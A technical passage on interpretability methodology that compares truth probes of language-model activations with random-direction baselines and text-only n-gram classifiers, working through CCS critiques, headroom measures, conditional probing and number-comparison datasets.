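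The derivation also assumes balanced classes, roughly normal projections and a large test set. For language models, the most doubtful assumption is that variance is widely spread. If a few directions hold most of the variance, $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$ changes a lot from draw to draw. In the extreme case, with $a = 1$ and nearly all the variance in one direction, random directions average about 81% instead of 75% if that direction is perpendicular to the line between the class means. If it is parallel to that line, nearly every random direction scores about 84%. The formula therefore helps explain why random directions can do well, but measuring the actual baseline requires drawing and scoring them.

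### Roger's experiments and Burns's reply

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, scored CCS probes at their usual random initialization, without training them. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only easy datasets, where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of these datasets under the original work's sign rule. CCS still did better, but Roger recommended that future work compare probes with this baseline rather than with 50%.

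UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 entries. If their variance were spread evenly across all directions, an average accuracy of 75% for random directions would put each class mean 32 standard deviations from the midpoint between the two, and CCS should make almost no errors. CCS did make some errors, so a few directions that correlate with the answers probably held much of the variance.

In a comment on Roger's post, Burns accepted the baseline but disputed the description of CCS as better "but not by a huge margin", because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%. He also doubted that random directions would do as well on most models and datasets, since UnifiedQA was trained on similar tasks and these datasets were the easiest.

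Their other disagreement was about whether CCS finds a unique direction. Roger ran it 20 times, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with one probe trained on all datasets together, removing CCS's first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there are at least 20 truth-like directions and that picking out the model's beliefs among them might be hard.

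Burns replied that 20 orthogonal directions needn't be 20 different features. Two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space have many possible boundaries between them, and these boundaries may all classify the statements alike. Roger gave a toy example in the same discussion. Suppose every true statement has the activation $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and every false one has $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$. Each coordinate is then a perfect classifier orthogonal to all the others, yet they all make the same predictions. Checking whether this happens with real activations would require comparing the 20 probes' predictions statement by statement, not just their accuracies.

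Roger also removed a single direction, the difference between the class means, from the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is "functionally one truth-like feature". Removing this direction makes the class means coincide, so $a$ in the formula above becomes 0 and the expected accuracy becomes 50%.

Another commenter got the same collapse from made-up data and suggested that it was a fact about linear algebra. Roger agreed that it isn't specific to neural networks, but pointed out that it doesn't always happen, because outliers can shift the means so that a classifier still beats 50% after the removal. The collapse also doesn't show that the removed direction represents truth, since a difference of means can include shortcuts.

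Even if many directions classify statements the same way, the feature they share may not be truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over other yes-or-no properties. For any such property $h$ of the questions, consider a probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$. Its two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so its loss is zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can produce these outputs.

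Farquhar et al. (2023) added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews and trained CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. The 50 runs differed only in their random starting values, and many of them separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes mostly predicted her opinion. A probe that detects the inserted word could far exceed a random-direction baseline when scored on labels for that word, so beating the baseline shows only that training found a specific feature, which may not be truth.

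### Running the baseline on current probes

Researchers should tune random directions the same way they tuned the trained probe. A supervised probe gets its sign and cut-off from the training statements, so each random direction should too. If the researcher chose the probe's sign on the test set, they should also choose each random direction's sign there. If they picked the probe's best layer, each random draw should go through the same layer scan and keep its own best score. Farquhar and colleagues followed much of this procedure for CCS. They applied the same sign rule to 50 random probes and plotted the full distribution of accuracies.

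Two papers on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, show why these details matter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored random directions at every layer of six models, using ten random seeds. The average AUROC stayed near 0.5, but symmetry alone guarantees this over many draws if the sign of each direction is not chosen to fit the data. The individual scores also stayed close to 0.5, which is more informative because it means that few directions separated the two kinds of prompt in either orientation.

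*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.814 for its probe and 0.476 ± 0.102 for ten random directions at the same layer. If 0.102 is the standard deviation, flipping the directions that scored below 0.5 would raise the random average to about 0.58, still well below the probe's score. The comparison also favors the probe because its score is the highest of any layer on the same 120 test items, while the random directions were tested only at that layer.

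Ten draws are also too few for a strong test. If $B$ random directions go through the same procedure as the probe, the usual conservative p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of draws that score at least as high as the probe}}{B + 1}$$

With ten draws, it can't go below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the probe beats them all. With 2,000, it can reach 0.0005.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested a probe for conflict between a model's memory and the text in its prompt. It compared the probe with 2,000 random directions, drawn in three different ways, and corrected for testing 21 layers. The probe's AUROC reached 0.94 at its best layer, but many of its scores fell within the wide range covered by the random directions. These included scores of 0.22 and 0.18 at two early layers, which would look like strong evidence of a reversed signal if compared only with the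 chance level of 0.5. At layers 23 and 25, the probe beat its shuffled-label control but not the random directions, and the paper doesn't count those layers as signal.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a published score for evaluation awareness, defined as the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Because this score ignores the sign and keeps the best layer, even a meaningless direction will score above zero. Noël built such directions from the published data, which pair each question's activations under two different answers. The published direction is the average difference within these pairs, and Noël randomly flipped the signs of the differences before averaging. Across four models and two prompt formats, the resulting directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the published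 score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.

Noël also tried purely random vectors, but found them harder to draw fairly when scanning layers. A real probe direction changes gradually from one layer to the next, so drawing random vectors independently at each layer would give them more separate chances at a high score and raise the baseline too far. Noël therefore matched the random vectors' correlation between neighbouring layers to that of the real directions. The random vectors still diverged faster across widely separated layers, so Noël treated the sign-flipped directions as the main control.

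*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tests its truth direction against a control with randomly swapped labels. It chooses the direction's sign and best layer using only training data. In each of 200 control runs, it then randomly swaps "true" and "false" within pairs of statements, repeats the entire 29-layer scan, and records the best score. None of the 200 scores matched the real result, which gives a p-value of 1/201. This procedure would also suit a random-direction baseline well, if one kept the real labels and replaced the fitted direction with a random one.

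A truth probe whose accuracy falls inside the random range may still separate true statements from false ones reliably, but its accuracy is no evidence for its particular direction. The direction does matter if the accuracy is far above the range, though on *larger_than* it could still represent "the first number is bigger" rather than truth.

### Random projections and random steering vectors

A random-projection control trains a probe on many random directions at once. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* when probing for features such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. They randomly projected each activation down to 64 numbers, and probes trained on the full activations generally did better than probes trained on the projections.

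This comparison tests how much information survives compression, and its baseline can be far above chance. In the earlier example with 1,024 entries, a single random direction averaged 52%. Projecting onto 64 random directions keeps about 64/1,024 of the squared distance between the class means, so each mean lies half a standard deviation from the midpoint instead of two. Given enough training data, a probe trained on that projection would reach about 69%, which should not be mistaken for the accuracy of an arbitrary direction.

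Other controls with similar names also involve training a probe. The "random probes" in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) are classifiers trained on random numbers in place of activations, so they can learn only how common each label is. Bao and colleagues trained truth probes on a network with random weights, which tests what the language model's own training contributed.

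In steering experiments, which add a probe's direction to the activations, a random vector of the same length serves as a control. It shows how much any push of that size would change the model's answer. Yu and colleagues also matched the layer, strength and sign of the push. They required the probe's direction to move judgments of responsibility or blame the way psychological theory predicts, and to do so more than the random vector did on significantly more than half of the questions. It also had to beat a shuffled-label direction and no intervention. At 60% of the network's depth, 33 of 50 combinations of model, feature and task passed, compared with nine at the final layer.

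The result of such a test depends on how the researcher draws the vectors. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three ways:

| Random vector | What it keeps from the real one |
|---|---|
| Any direction in activation space | Only its length |
| A direction within the eight that hold the most activation variance | Its length and the main directions in which activations vary |
| The average of the real pair differences, each with a random sign | Its length, the paired data and the method of construction |

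The random-sign version uses the same idea as Noël's main control for probes. *SteerCheck* designated it in advance as the strictest of the three, but random-sign vectors can still overlap with the real direction. If these vectors also change the model's answers, part of their effect may come from that overlap.

Steering controls can't replace a random-direction baseline for accuracy, because a direction can change the model's answers and still classify statements poorly, as Marks and Tegmark's *likely* direction did.

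## Predicting the truth label from the words alone

A text-only classifier learns to predict the same truth labels as the probe from the same statements, using only their words. Its accuracy on held-out statements is the text-only floor. If the probe's accuracy is close to this floor, that accuracy is little evidence that the probe reads truth.

### Turning a statement into numbers

The simplest way to give a classifier a sentence is to count its words. A bag of words records how often each word in the vocabulary occurs and ignores their order. An n-gram is a run of *n* neighbouring words or characters. For the statement "The city of Baghdad is not in China", these features look like this:

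| Features | Examples | What they keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Baghdad, China, city, not | Which words occur | Word order |
| Word 2-grams | "Baghdad is", "is not", "in China" | Order of adjacent words | Links between distant words, such as Baghdad and China |
| Character 3-grams | Bag, agh, ghd, Chi, hin | Spelling, including parts of unfamiliar words | Most of the order, and many whole words |

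"China is not in the city of Baghdad" has the same bag of words as the original but different 2-grams. Character n-grams help with words that never occurred in training. For example, a classifier that has learned a weight for "stan" from Uzbekistan can apply it to Kazakhstan.

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) keeps the same features but gives more weight to rare ones. In its basic form, the weight of feature $f$ in statement $s$ is

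$$w(f,s) = \mathrm{tf}(f,s)\,\ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(f)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}$ is the number of times $f$ occurs in $s$, $N$ is the number of training statements and $\mathrm{df}$ is the number that contain $f$. Every statement in *neg_cities* contains "not", so its weight there is $\ln 1 = 0$. If two statements out of 1,000 contain "Baghdad", its weight is $\ln 500$, or about 6.2.

The usual text-only classifier is a logistic regression on these weights. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, tried four inputs: single words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the length of the prompt. It used the character sequences as its baseline because they worked best.

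### A fair comparison with the probe

The text-only classifier should go through the same steps as the probe:

1. Use the same split into training and test statements.
2. Build the vocabulary and the TF-IDF weights from the training statements only.
3. Set aside some training statements for validation, fit several kinds of classifier on the rest, and choose the one that does best on the validation statements.
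4. Refit that classifier on all the training statements and score it once on the test statements.

The number of training statements matters because a text classifier with more labels can learn more cues, which raises the floor.

Garg chooses among a linear classifier, two versions of gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and a small neural network, all using TF-IDF weights for single words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters. On the negated Spanish translations, gradient boosting scored highest on the validation data but got 0.49 on the test data, while the linear classifier got 0.56. Choosing on the test data would have raised the baseline by 0.07, or about five of the 71 statements.

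*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe's accuracy as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of both the text classifier and always guessing the most common label. It reports the probe's peak accuracy minus the accuracy of the strongest baseline. Researchers who use this measure should choose the peak layer on validation data too.

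Using the same procedure for the baseline and the probe matters most when the result is in dispute. According to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a critique by Wang and colleagues found that simple n-gram classifiers detect malicious inputs about as well as probes do. *Regime-Conditional Verification* instead probes for whether a safety classifier's verdict is correct. To see whether the same criticism applied, it tested n-gram features with the same splits, random seeds and calibration as its probe.

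### Floor, ceiling and share of headroom

A gain of five points over the floor is large if the floor is 0.94 and small if it is 0.50. Garg, an independent researcher, proposes a scale for such gains in an October 2026 preprint. Let $T$ be the quantity that the probe predicts, $O$ some restricted information about the input, and $I$ the full input. For a numerical target, the floor and the ceiling are

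$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

These are the largest shares of the target's variance that any predictor could explain from $O$ and from $I$. The difference between them is the headroom. For truth labels, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance, and the share of headroom is

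$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

If the maximum score is 1, a probe that scores 0.95 closes 90% of the gap between a baseline of 0.50 and the maximum, but only half of the gap if the baseline is 0.90.

The formal definition doesn't quite fit truth labels, because someone who knew geography could label the *cities* statements from their word counts. The best predictor from the words would then be as good as the best one from the full input, leaving no headroom. Garg's estimated floor is therefore the accuracy a classifier can reach from the words using only the probe's training statements. The headroom above it is what the language model can add, either from knowledge acquired in training or by computing something from the statement.

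Garg sets the ceiling for truth to 1 because the training statements don't supply the facts needed to estimate it. This can make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose a dataset has a floor of 0.62 and enough wrong labels that a perfect truth probe would score 0.90. A probe that scores 0.76 recovers half of the headroom between 0.62 and 0.90, but only 37% if the ceiling is set to 1. A text classifier that misses some cues has the opposite effect, because it makes the floor too low and the share too high. Garg therefore treats the shares as approximate.

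### Floors within the truth datasets

Garg computed floors for Marks and Tegmark's datasets, including the last three in this table, which Marks and Tegmark borrowed from other sources. The *conj* and *disj* datasets join two statements about cities with "and" or "or".

| Dataset | Floor | 95% interval | Above chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 | No |
| neg_cities | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 | No |
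| sp_en_trans | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 | Barely |
| neg_sp_en_trans | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 | No |
| cities_cities_conj | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 | Borderline |
| cities_cities_disj | 0.53 | 0.48–0.59 | No |
| companies_true_false | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 | No |
| common_claim_true_false | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 | Yes |
| counterfact_true_false | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 | Yes, slightly |

Chance is 0.51 for the two translation datasets and 0.50 for the others.

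The low floor for *cities* follows from how the dataset and the linear classifier work. A linear classifier on n-grams gives each statement a score of the form $s(c,k) = b + u(c) + v(k)$, where $u$ depends only on the city and $v$ only on the country. Therefore

$$s(\text{Baghdad}, \text{Iraq}) + s(\text{Beijing}, \text{China}) = s(\text{Baghdad}, \text{China}) + s(\text{Beijing}, \text{Iraq})$$

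The two statements on the left are true and the two on the right are false. The two sides have equal totals, so no cut-off can put both true statements above it and both false ones below. The classifier could still do well if statements about some cities or countries were true more often than statements about others, but Marks and Tegmark balanced the dataset to prevent that. Memorising cities can push the classifier's accuracy slightly below 0.50, just as it can for a probe.

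The 0.65 for *sp_en_trans* is weaker evidence of a cue in the wording than it looks. It amounts to about 46 correct answers out of 71, when guessing would give about 36. With nine datasets in the table, one result like this could be luck. The negated dataset has the same word pairs with opposite labels, so a real cue should work there too, but the floor there is 0.49. Both intervals are still wide enough to allow a modest cue.

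The floor matters most for *common_claim*, where the interval is far from chance. A probe that scored 0.70 there would recover only 21% of the headroom. The floor for *counterfact* is three points above chance. This difference is clear only because the dataset is large, and it has little effect on the interpretation of a probe's score.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A cue learned from one dataset may not exist in another, so Garg computes a transfer floor by training the text-only classifier on the probe's source dataset and testing it unchanged on the target dataset. Garg compares this floor with the published scores of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes on the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2.

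| Training data | Test data | Transfer floor (95% interval) | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities and neg_cities | neg_sp_en_trans | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities | neg_cities | 0.35 (0.32–0.37) | 0.75 | 0.37 |

In the first row, the training data teach the classifier almost nothing that it can use on the test data. City names don't appear in the translation statements. "Not" does, but it appears in all of them, so it can't separate the true ones from the false ones. For the smaller model, the share of headroom is

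$$U = \frac{0.96 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.92$$

and for the larger one it is 0.98. Moving the floor to either end of its interval changes the first figure only to 0.91 or 0.93. These results are strong evidence that the probes don't depend on particular words. They don't exclude a feature other than truth that the model represents for cities and Spanish words alike.

The formula gives misleading results in the second row. For the larger model, it gives (0.37 − 0.35)/0.65, or 0.03, which is positive even though the probe does worse than guessing. A coin flip would score 0.50 and "recover" 23% of the headroom. The floor of 0.35 understates how well the words predict the label, because reversing the classifier's answers would make it right 65% of the time. The best possible predictor from the words can't be worse than chance, so Garg doesn't apply the formula when an estimated floor is far below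 chance. Garg keeps floors slightly below chance, such as the 0.46 for *cities*, because sampling noise can produce them.

Gradient boosting scored 0.35 because it had memorised city–country pairs. Every pair was new during validation, so no classifier did well, and the choice of gradient boosting was close to arbitrary. When Garg refitted it on the full source data, it memorised pairs such as Baghdad and Iraq. *neg_cities* repeats every pair with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so the memorised answers were wrong. The linear classifier scored 0.47 because it can't store pairs, as the equation above shows.

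The smaller model's probe has a raw score of 0.75, well above chance. The larger model's probe scores 0.37, close to the text classifier's 0.35, but this doesn't show that the probe memorised pairs too. A probe would also score below chance if it read some feature whose link to truth reverses under negation.

### When a probe only matches the floor

A probe that scores no higher than the text-only classifier may still be relying on something other than the words. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that succeeding with only part of the input shows that a cue exists, but doesn't show that models use it.

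Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. In Garg's analysis, n-grams of the same conversations predict these attributes with accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays, written so that the attribute would show in the text. The probe scores would be the same whether the model formed an accurate picture of its user or merely passed on the wording, so the data can't distinguish the two cases.

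One way to test whether a truth probe relies on cues similar to a text classifier's is to compare their predictions statement by statement. Suppose both score 62% on *common_claim*. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 53% of statements ($0.62^2 + 0.38^2$). Much higher agreement would suggest that they use similar cues, although it could also arise because some statements are easy for any method.

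A more direct test would be to rewrite statements so that the words associated with "true" change but the truth value stays the same. If the probe's scores change with the words, the probe uses them. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger proposed a similar use of counterfactual examples to test whether models that receive the full input depend on cues in one part of it.

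Very high floors also make the share of headroom unstable. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which probes for answers that flatter the user, a TF-IDF classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions answered by a Gemma model, leaving only 0.03 of headroom. The probes for that model beat TF-IDF by 0.01 to 0.03, which could be anywhere from a third of that headroom to all of it. Garg's shares for the user-attribute probes range from −1.17 to 0.27 for the same reason, so Garg compares the raw scores instead.

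### Adding the activations to the words

Subtracting the floor from the probe's accuracy assumes that the activations contain whatever the words do. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the counterexample of a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word's identity doesn't determine it. Such cases are rare, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a baseline that uses only the word's identity. The subtraction would give a negative result even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

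Conditional probing gives the baseline features to both probes. If $B$ is the baseline and $\phi(X)$ the activations, one probe receives both, and the other receives $B$ with zeros in place of the activations:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

When performance is the negative log loss, this estimates conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information. This is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label once the baseline is known, using only a specified family of classifiers, such as linear ones.

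Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to the puzzle about ELMo's layers, using the word embeddings as the baseline. For coarse part-of-speech tags, subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer is still ahead, but the gap is halved because conditional probing doesn't penalize the second layer for lacking information that the embeddings already contain. In RoBERTa, a deeper language model, part-of-speech information beyond that in the embeddings also lasted into later layers than subtraction had suggested.

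The baseline for a truth probe can be the n-grams. On *cities*, where the words alone predict the label no better than chance, subtraction and conditional probing should give almost the same answer. They can differ on *common_claim*. If a probe and a text classifier each score 62%, with normally distributed scores and independent errors, a classifier that uses both would reach about 67%. Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's would then give a gain of zero, while conditional probing would give a gain of five points.

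Garg combines the two ideas by dividing the conditional gain by the headroom. With ideal predictors, this share is never smaller than $U$, and the difference comes from information in the baseline that the activations have lost. Garg compared both measures on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, using a baseline that tracks where each player placed discs but ignores the captures that flip them. When the probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, adding activations changed accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767. When the labels were the current player's discs, the opponent's discs or empty, accuracy rose from 0.808 to 0.989. Garg reached the same conclusion with both measures in each case.

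Garg objects that the gain measured by conditional probing also depends on the headroom, or how much there is to gain. In a simulated task where the right answer was known, changing the data cut the gain from 0.58 to 0.31, but it also cut the headroom from 0.62 to 0.33. The model recovered about 95% of the headroom both times, so the smaller gain does not show that the representation got worse.

A joint probe can easily overfit a small truth dataset. An ordinary probe can already fit any labelling of the Spanish training statements, and a joint probe has even more inputs. A gain of zero might therefore be due to overfitting rather than to what the activations contain.

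### Cues that n-grams miss

A low baseline score shows only that one kind of classifier found no cue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with a task in which a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that only the two code words together revealed the label. A classifier that reads only one of the sentences can't find the pattern, but one that reads both can use it to score perfectly.

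The original data had a similar pattern. A classifier that read only the second sentence scored 70.10%. One that also read the last noun of the first sentence scored 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that had seemed free of such cues. In one of these, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the first ended in "camera". People near cameras were smiling in similar training examples, so "camera" and "crying" together pointed to a contradiction.

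The same gap exists for truth datasets. Suppose the city and country in a statement shared a first letter more often when the statement was true. A linear n-gram classifier would miss this cue, because it depends on the combination of city and country. A decision tree could learn it in principle but might need more examples. If the language model's activations encoded whether the first letters matched, a linear probe could use that and score well above the floor without reading truth.

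Removing examples that a text classifier labels easily doesn't fully solve the problem. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used a bag-of-words classifier to filter out synthetic training examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial". This removes obvious cues, but Feng and colleagues warn that filtering can leave a dataset just hard enough to defeat the classifier that did the filtering. They cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset filtered this way that the language model BERT then solved easily.

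Test examples whose wording points to the wrong answer are more informative. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, probed for what a user's request requires, such as information from outside the conversation. In one of their 220 misleading requests, the user asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the answer, 44, is already in the request. Probes on four language models beat the strongest text baseline on the misleading requests by 19.55 to 23.64 percentage points. GPT-5 wrote the candidate requests, so the test covers only the kinds of misleading cue that it produced.

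An average can also hide a category in which the words alone are enough to predict the label. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to identify the steps in a model's written reasoning. In all three models, the probes beat the better of two text classifiers overall. The main exception was the step of breaking a problem into parts, where the text classifier did slightly better. Models tend to introduce that step with stock phrases.

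### How much the text classifier should know

A stronger text classifier detects more cues than n-grams do, but a strong enough one also encodes facts. Choo and colleagues used three baselines of increasing strength: TF-IDF on words and word pairs, the same features plus character sequences, and sentence embeddings from E5, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector. E5 can recognise paraphrases that share no words. It was also trained on large amounts of text, so its vectors may encode facts such as Baghdad being in Iraq.

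That knowledge matters little for their task, but it matters a lot when the label is truth. A logistic regression on E5 embeddings is itself a probe on a pretrained language model. If it labelled *cities* with 95% accuracy, that would not be evidence that the wording alone revealed the labels. Subtracting 0.95 from a truth probe's score would then remove the ability the probe was meant to detect.

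A fully trained language model is even less suitable as a floor. McKenzie and colleagues compare their probes with language models prompted or fine-tuned to classify the same text, because they want to know whether a probe can replace a monitor that uses much more compute. For that purpose, the competitor should be as capable as possible.

The clearest boundary for a truth probe is Garg's, which lets the text classifier learn only from the probe's training statements. The classifier can use any features computed from the text, including length, punctuation and combinations of words, but no pretrained component. Under this restriction, it can't detect a cue expressed in many different ways. For example, if false statements in a dataset tended to sound exaggerated, the floor would be too low because n-grams treat "huge" and "enormous" as unrelated words.

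Where no single baseline is clearly right, Garg recommends reporting several in order of strength. Sentence embeddings can come last, provided that readers can see where the score jumps. On *cities*, n-grams score 0.46 and the balanced design leaves few cues in the wording, so a large jump with E5 would most likely come from its knowledge of geography. On *common_claim*, where n-grams already reach 0.62, a similar jump could come from knowledge of facts or from subtler cues in the wording. Accuracy alone couldn't distinguish the two.

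## Number words in comparison statements

Garg's text-only classifier does no better than guessing on *cities*, but it correctly labels 99% of held-out *larger_than* statements and 97% of *smaller_than* ones. A classifier can learn the values of a few number words from labelled examples, and those values are enough to put "sixty-one" and "seventy-four" in order, whereas judging whether Baghdad is in Iraq requires a fact that the sentence doesn't supply.

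### What each part of the sentence gives away

Marks and Tegmark filled in "x is larger than y" with every ordered pair of their 45 number words, so half of the 1,980 statements are true. Counting the statements therefore gives the best score a probe could get from any part of the wording alone.

| What a classifier can see | Correct statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every word, but not the order | 990 | 50.0% |
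| The units words of both numbers, in order | 1,170 | 59.1% |
| The tens word of the first number | 1,476 | 74.5% |
| The whole first number | 1,496 | 75.6% |
| The tens words of both numbers, in order | 1,800 | 90.9% |
| Both numbers, in order | 1,980 | 100% |

For the whole first number, suppose x is the $r$-th smallest of the 45 words. It is larger than $r-1$ of the others and smaller than $45-r$, so the better guess is right for whichever count is higher:

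$$\sum_{r=1}^{45}\max(r-1,\;45-r) = 1{,}496$$

Nearly all of that accuracy comes from the tens words. When the classifier sees only the tens words of both numbers, it correctly labels all 1,620 statements in which those words differ. On the other 360, such as "Sixty-one is larger than sixty-four", it has to guess and gets half right.

Without word order, the same vocabulary is worthless. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one" have the same bag of words and opposite labels, so whatever a classifier answers for that bag, it is right once and wrong once. (This assumes that it ignores capital letters, as text tools usually do. Otherwise, the capital would show which number comes first.)

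The mirrored statements also make a random split a weaker test, because about 80% of test statements have their mirror image in the training set. A classifier could score about 90% without using the size of the numbers, by flipping the training label for those statements and guessing on the rest.

### How word pairs restore the order

Garg's features include pairs of adjacent words. If the hyphen separates two words, as it does in common text tools, "one is" can come only from the first number and "than seventy" only from the second. A linear classifier can use such pairs to calculate the difference between the numbers. Here are weights that work, applied to "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four":

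| Features | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| "sixty", "seventy" | +60, +70 | +130 |
| "than seventy" | −140 | −140 |
| "one", "four" | −1, −4 | −5 |
| "one is" | +2 | +2 |

The total is −13, which is 61 − 74. The single words "sixty" and "seventy" add the tens of both numbers, and the pair subtracts the second number's tens twice, which leaves the first number's tens minus the second's. The units work the same way with the signs reversed. With matching weights for the other words, the total is x minus y for all 1,980 statements, and its sign gives the label. TF-IDF rescales the features, but the classifier can adjust its weights to compensate.

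There are only five tens words and nine units words to learn, and about 1,600 training statements. Garg's validation step chose the linear classifier for both datasets. The 95% intervals for its scores are 0.97–1.00 for *larger_than* and 0.96–0.99 for *smaller_than*.

These baseline scores leave a truth probe almost no room to do better. On *larger_than*, a probe that scores 1.00 beats the word baseline by 0.01, and one that scores 0.98 falls below it. Garg concludes that probes trained and tested within these two datasets show little beyond what is in the text.

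The cue comes from the meaning of the comparison rather than from how the dataset's makers filled the template. "x is larger than y" is true exactly when x exceeds y, so balancing the number words could not remove the cue from *larger_than* alone.

### The same cue inside a language model

A probe doesn't have to learn the values of the number words from its training labels, because language models already represent them. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The probes explained over 99.8% of the variance on a set that mixed ordinary decimals with scientific notation, and 51% on numbers taken from research papers, which may be dates, page numbers or measurements.

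Researchers disagree about whether language models represent numbers on a logarithmic or a linear scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites one earlier study that found a logarithmic scale and another whose probes fitted a linear scale better. A logarithmic scale would fit the observation that led Marks and Tegmark to leave out small numbers, since it puts one and ten about 13 times as far apart as fifty and sixty. The scale hardly matters for a comparison, because for any increasing function $f$, $f(x) - f(y)$ is positive exactly when $x$ is larger than $y$.

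Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a comparison step by step in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked the model to complete sentences of the form "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", using 1,000 pairs of two-digit numbers in both orders. The main steps were:

1. At layer 13, the activations at each number's position encode its size along a single direction.
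2. At layer 14, one attention head copies the first number's size to the second number's position, where it lies along a different direction. The two contributions add up to $v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers.
3. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results.
4. After layer 15's MLP, one direction encodes whether the first or the second number is larger.

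Hindupur and colleagues copied these activations between runs to test what they contribute. When they copied activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The activations therefore carried the information that the first number is larger, not the number 60.

A linear classifier can already identify the larger number after step 2, before the MLPs have compared the two. The sum at that point has the same form as the text classifier's score, with one contribution from each number. So a probe on *larger_than* could score close to 100% at such a layer by weighing the two sizes against each other. At a later layer, it could read the finished comparison. Neither signal is truth, because the model computes both even when the prompt contains no statement that could be true or false. The experiment used digits and a request for the maximum, so the steps may differ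 for *larger_than* sentences. It still shows that the rival feature exists in a fairly recent model and affects its answers.

### Reversing the comparison

"Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" is true, although its first number is the smaller one. A probe that has learned to detect "the first number is larger" on *larger_than* should therefore get *smaller_than* almost entirely wrong, while a truth probe should get it right. The scores for this transfer, with mass-mean probes on LLaMA-2, are:

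| Classifier trained on *larger_than* | Accuracy on *smaller_than* |
|---|---|
| Words only | 0.00 |
| Probe, 13B model | 0.07 |
| Probe, 70B model | 0.55 |

The text classifier never saw "smaller" in training, so it treats "x is smaller than y" as if the word were "larger". Its score rounds to 0.00, so it got fewer than ten of the 1,980 statements right. Because this floor is so far below chance, Garg again compares the raw scores instead of calculating a share of headroom.

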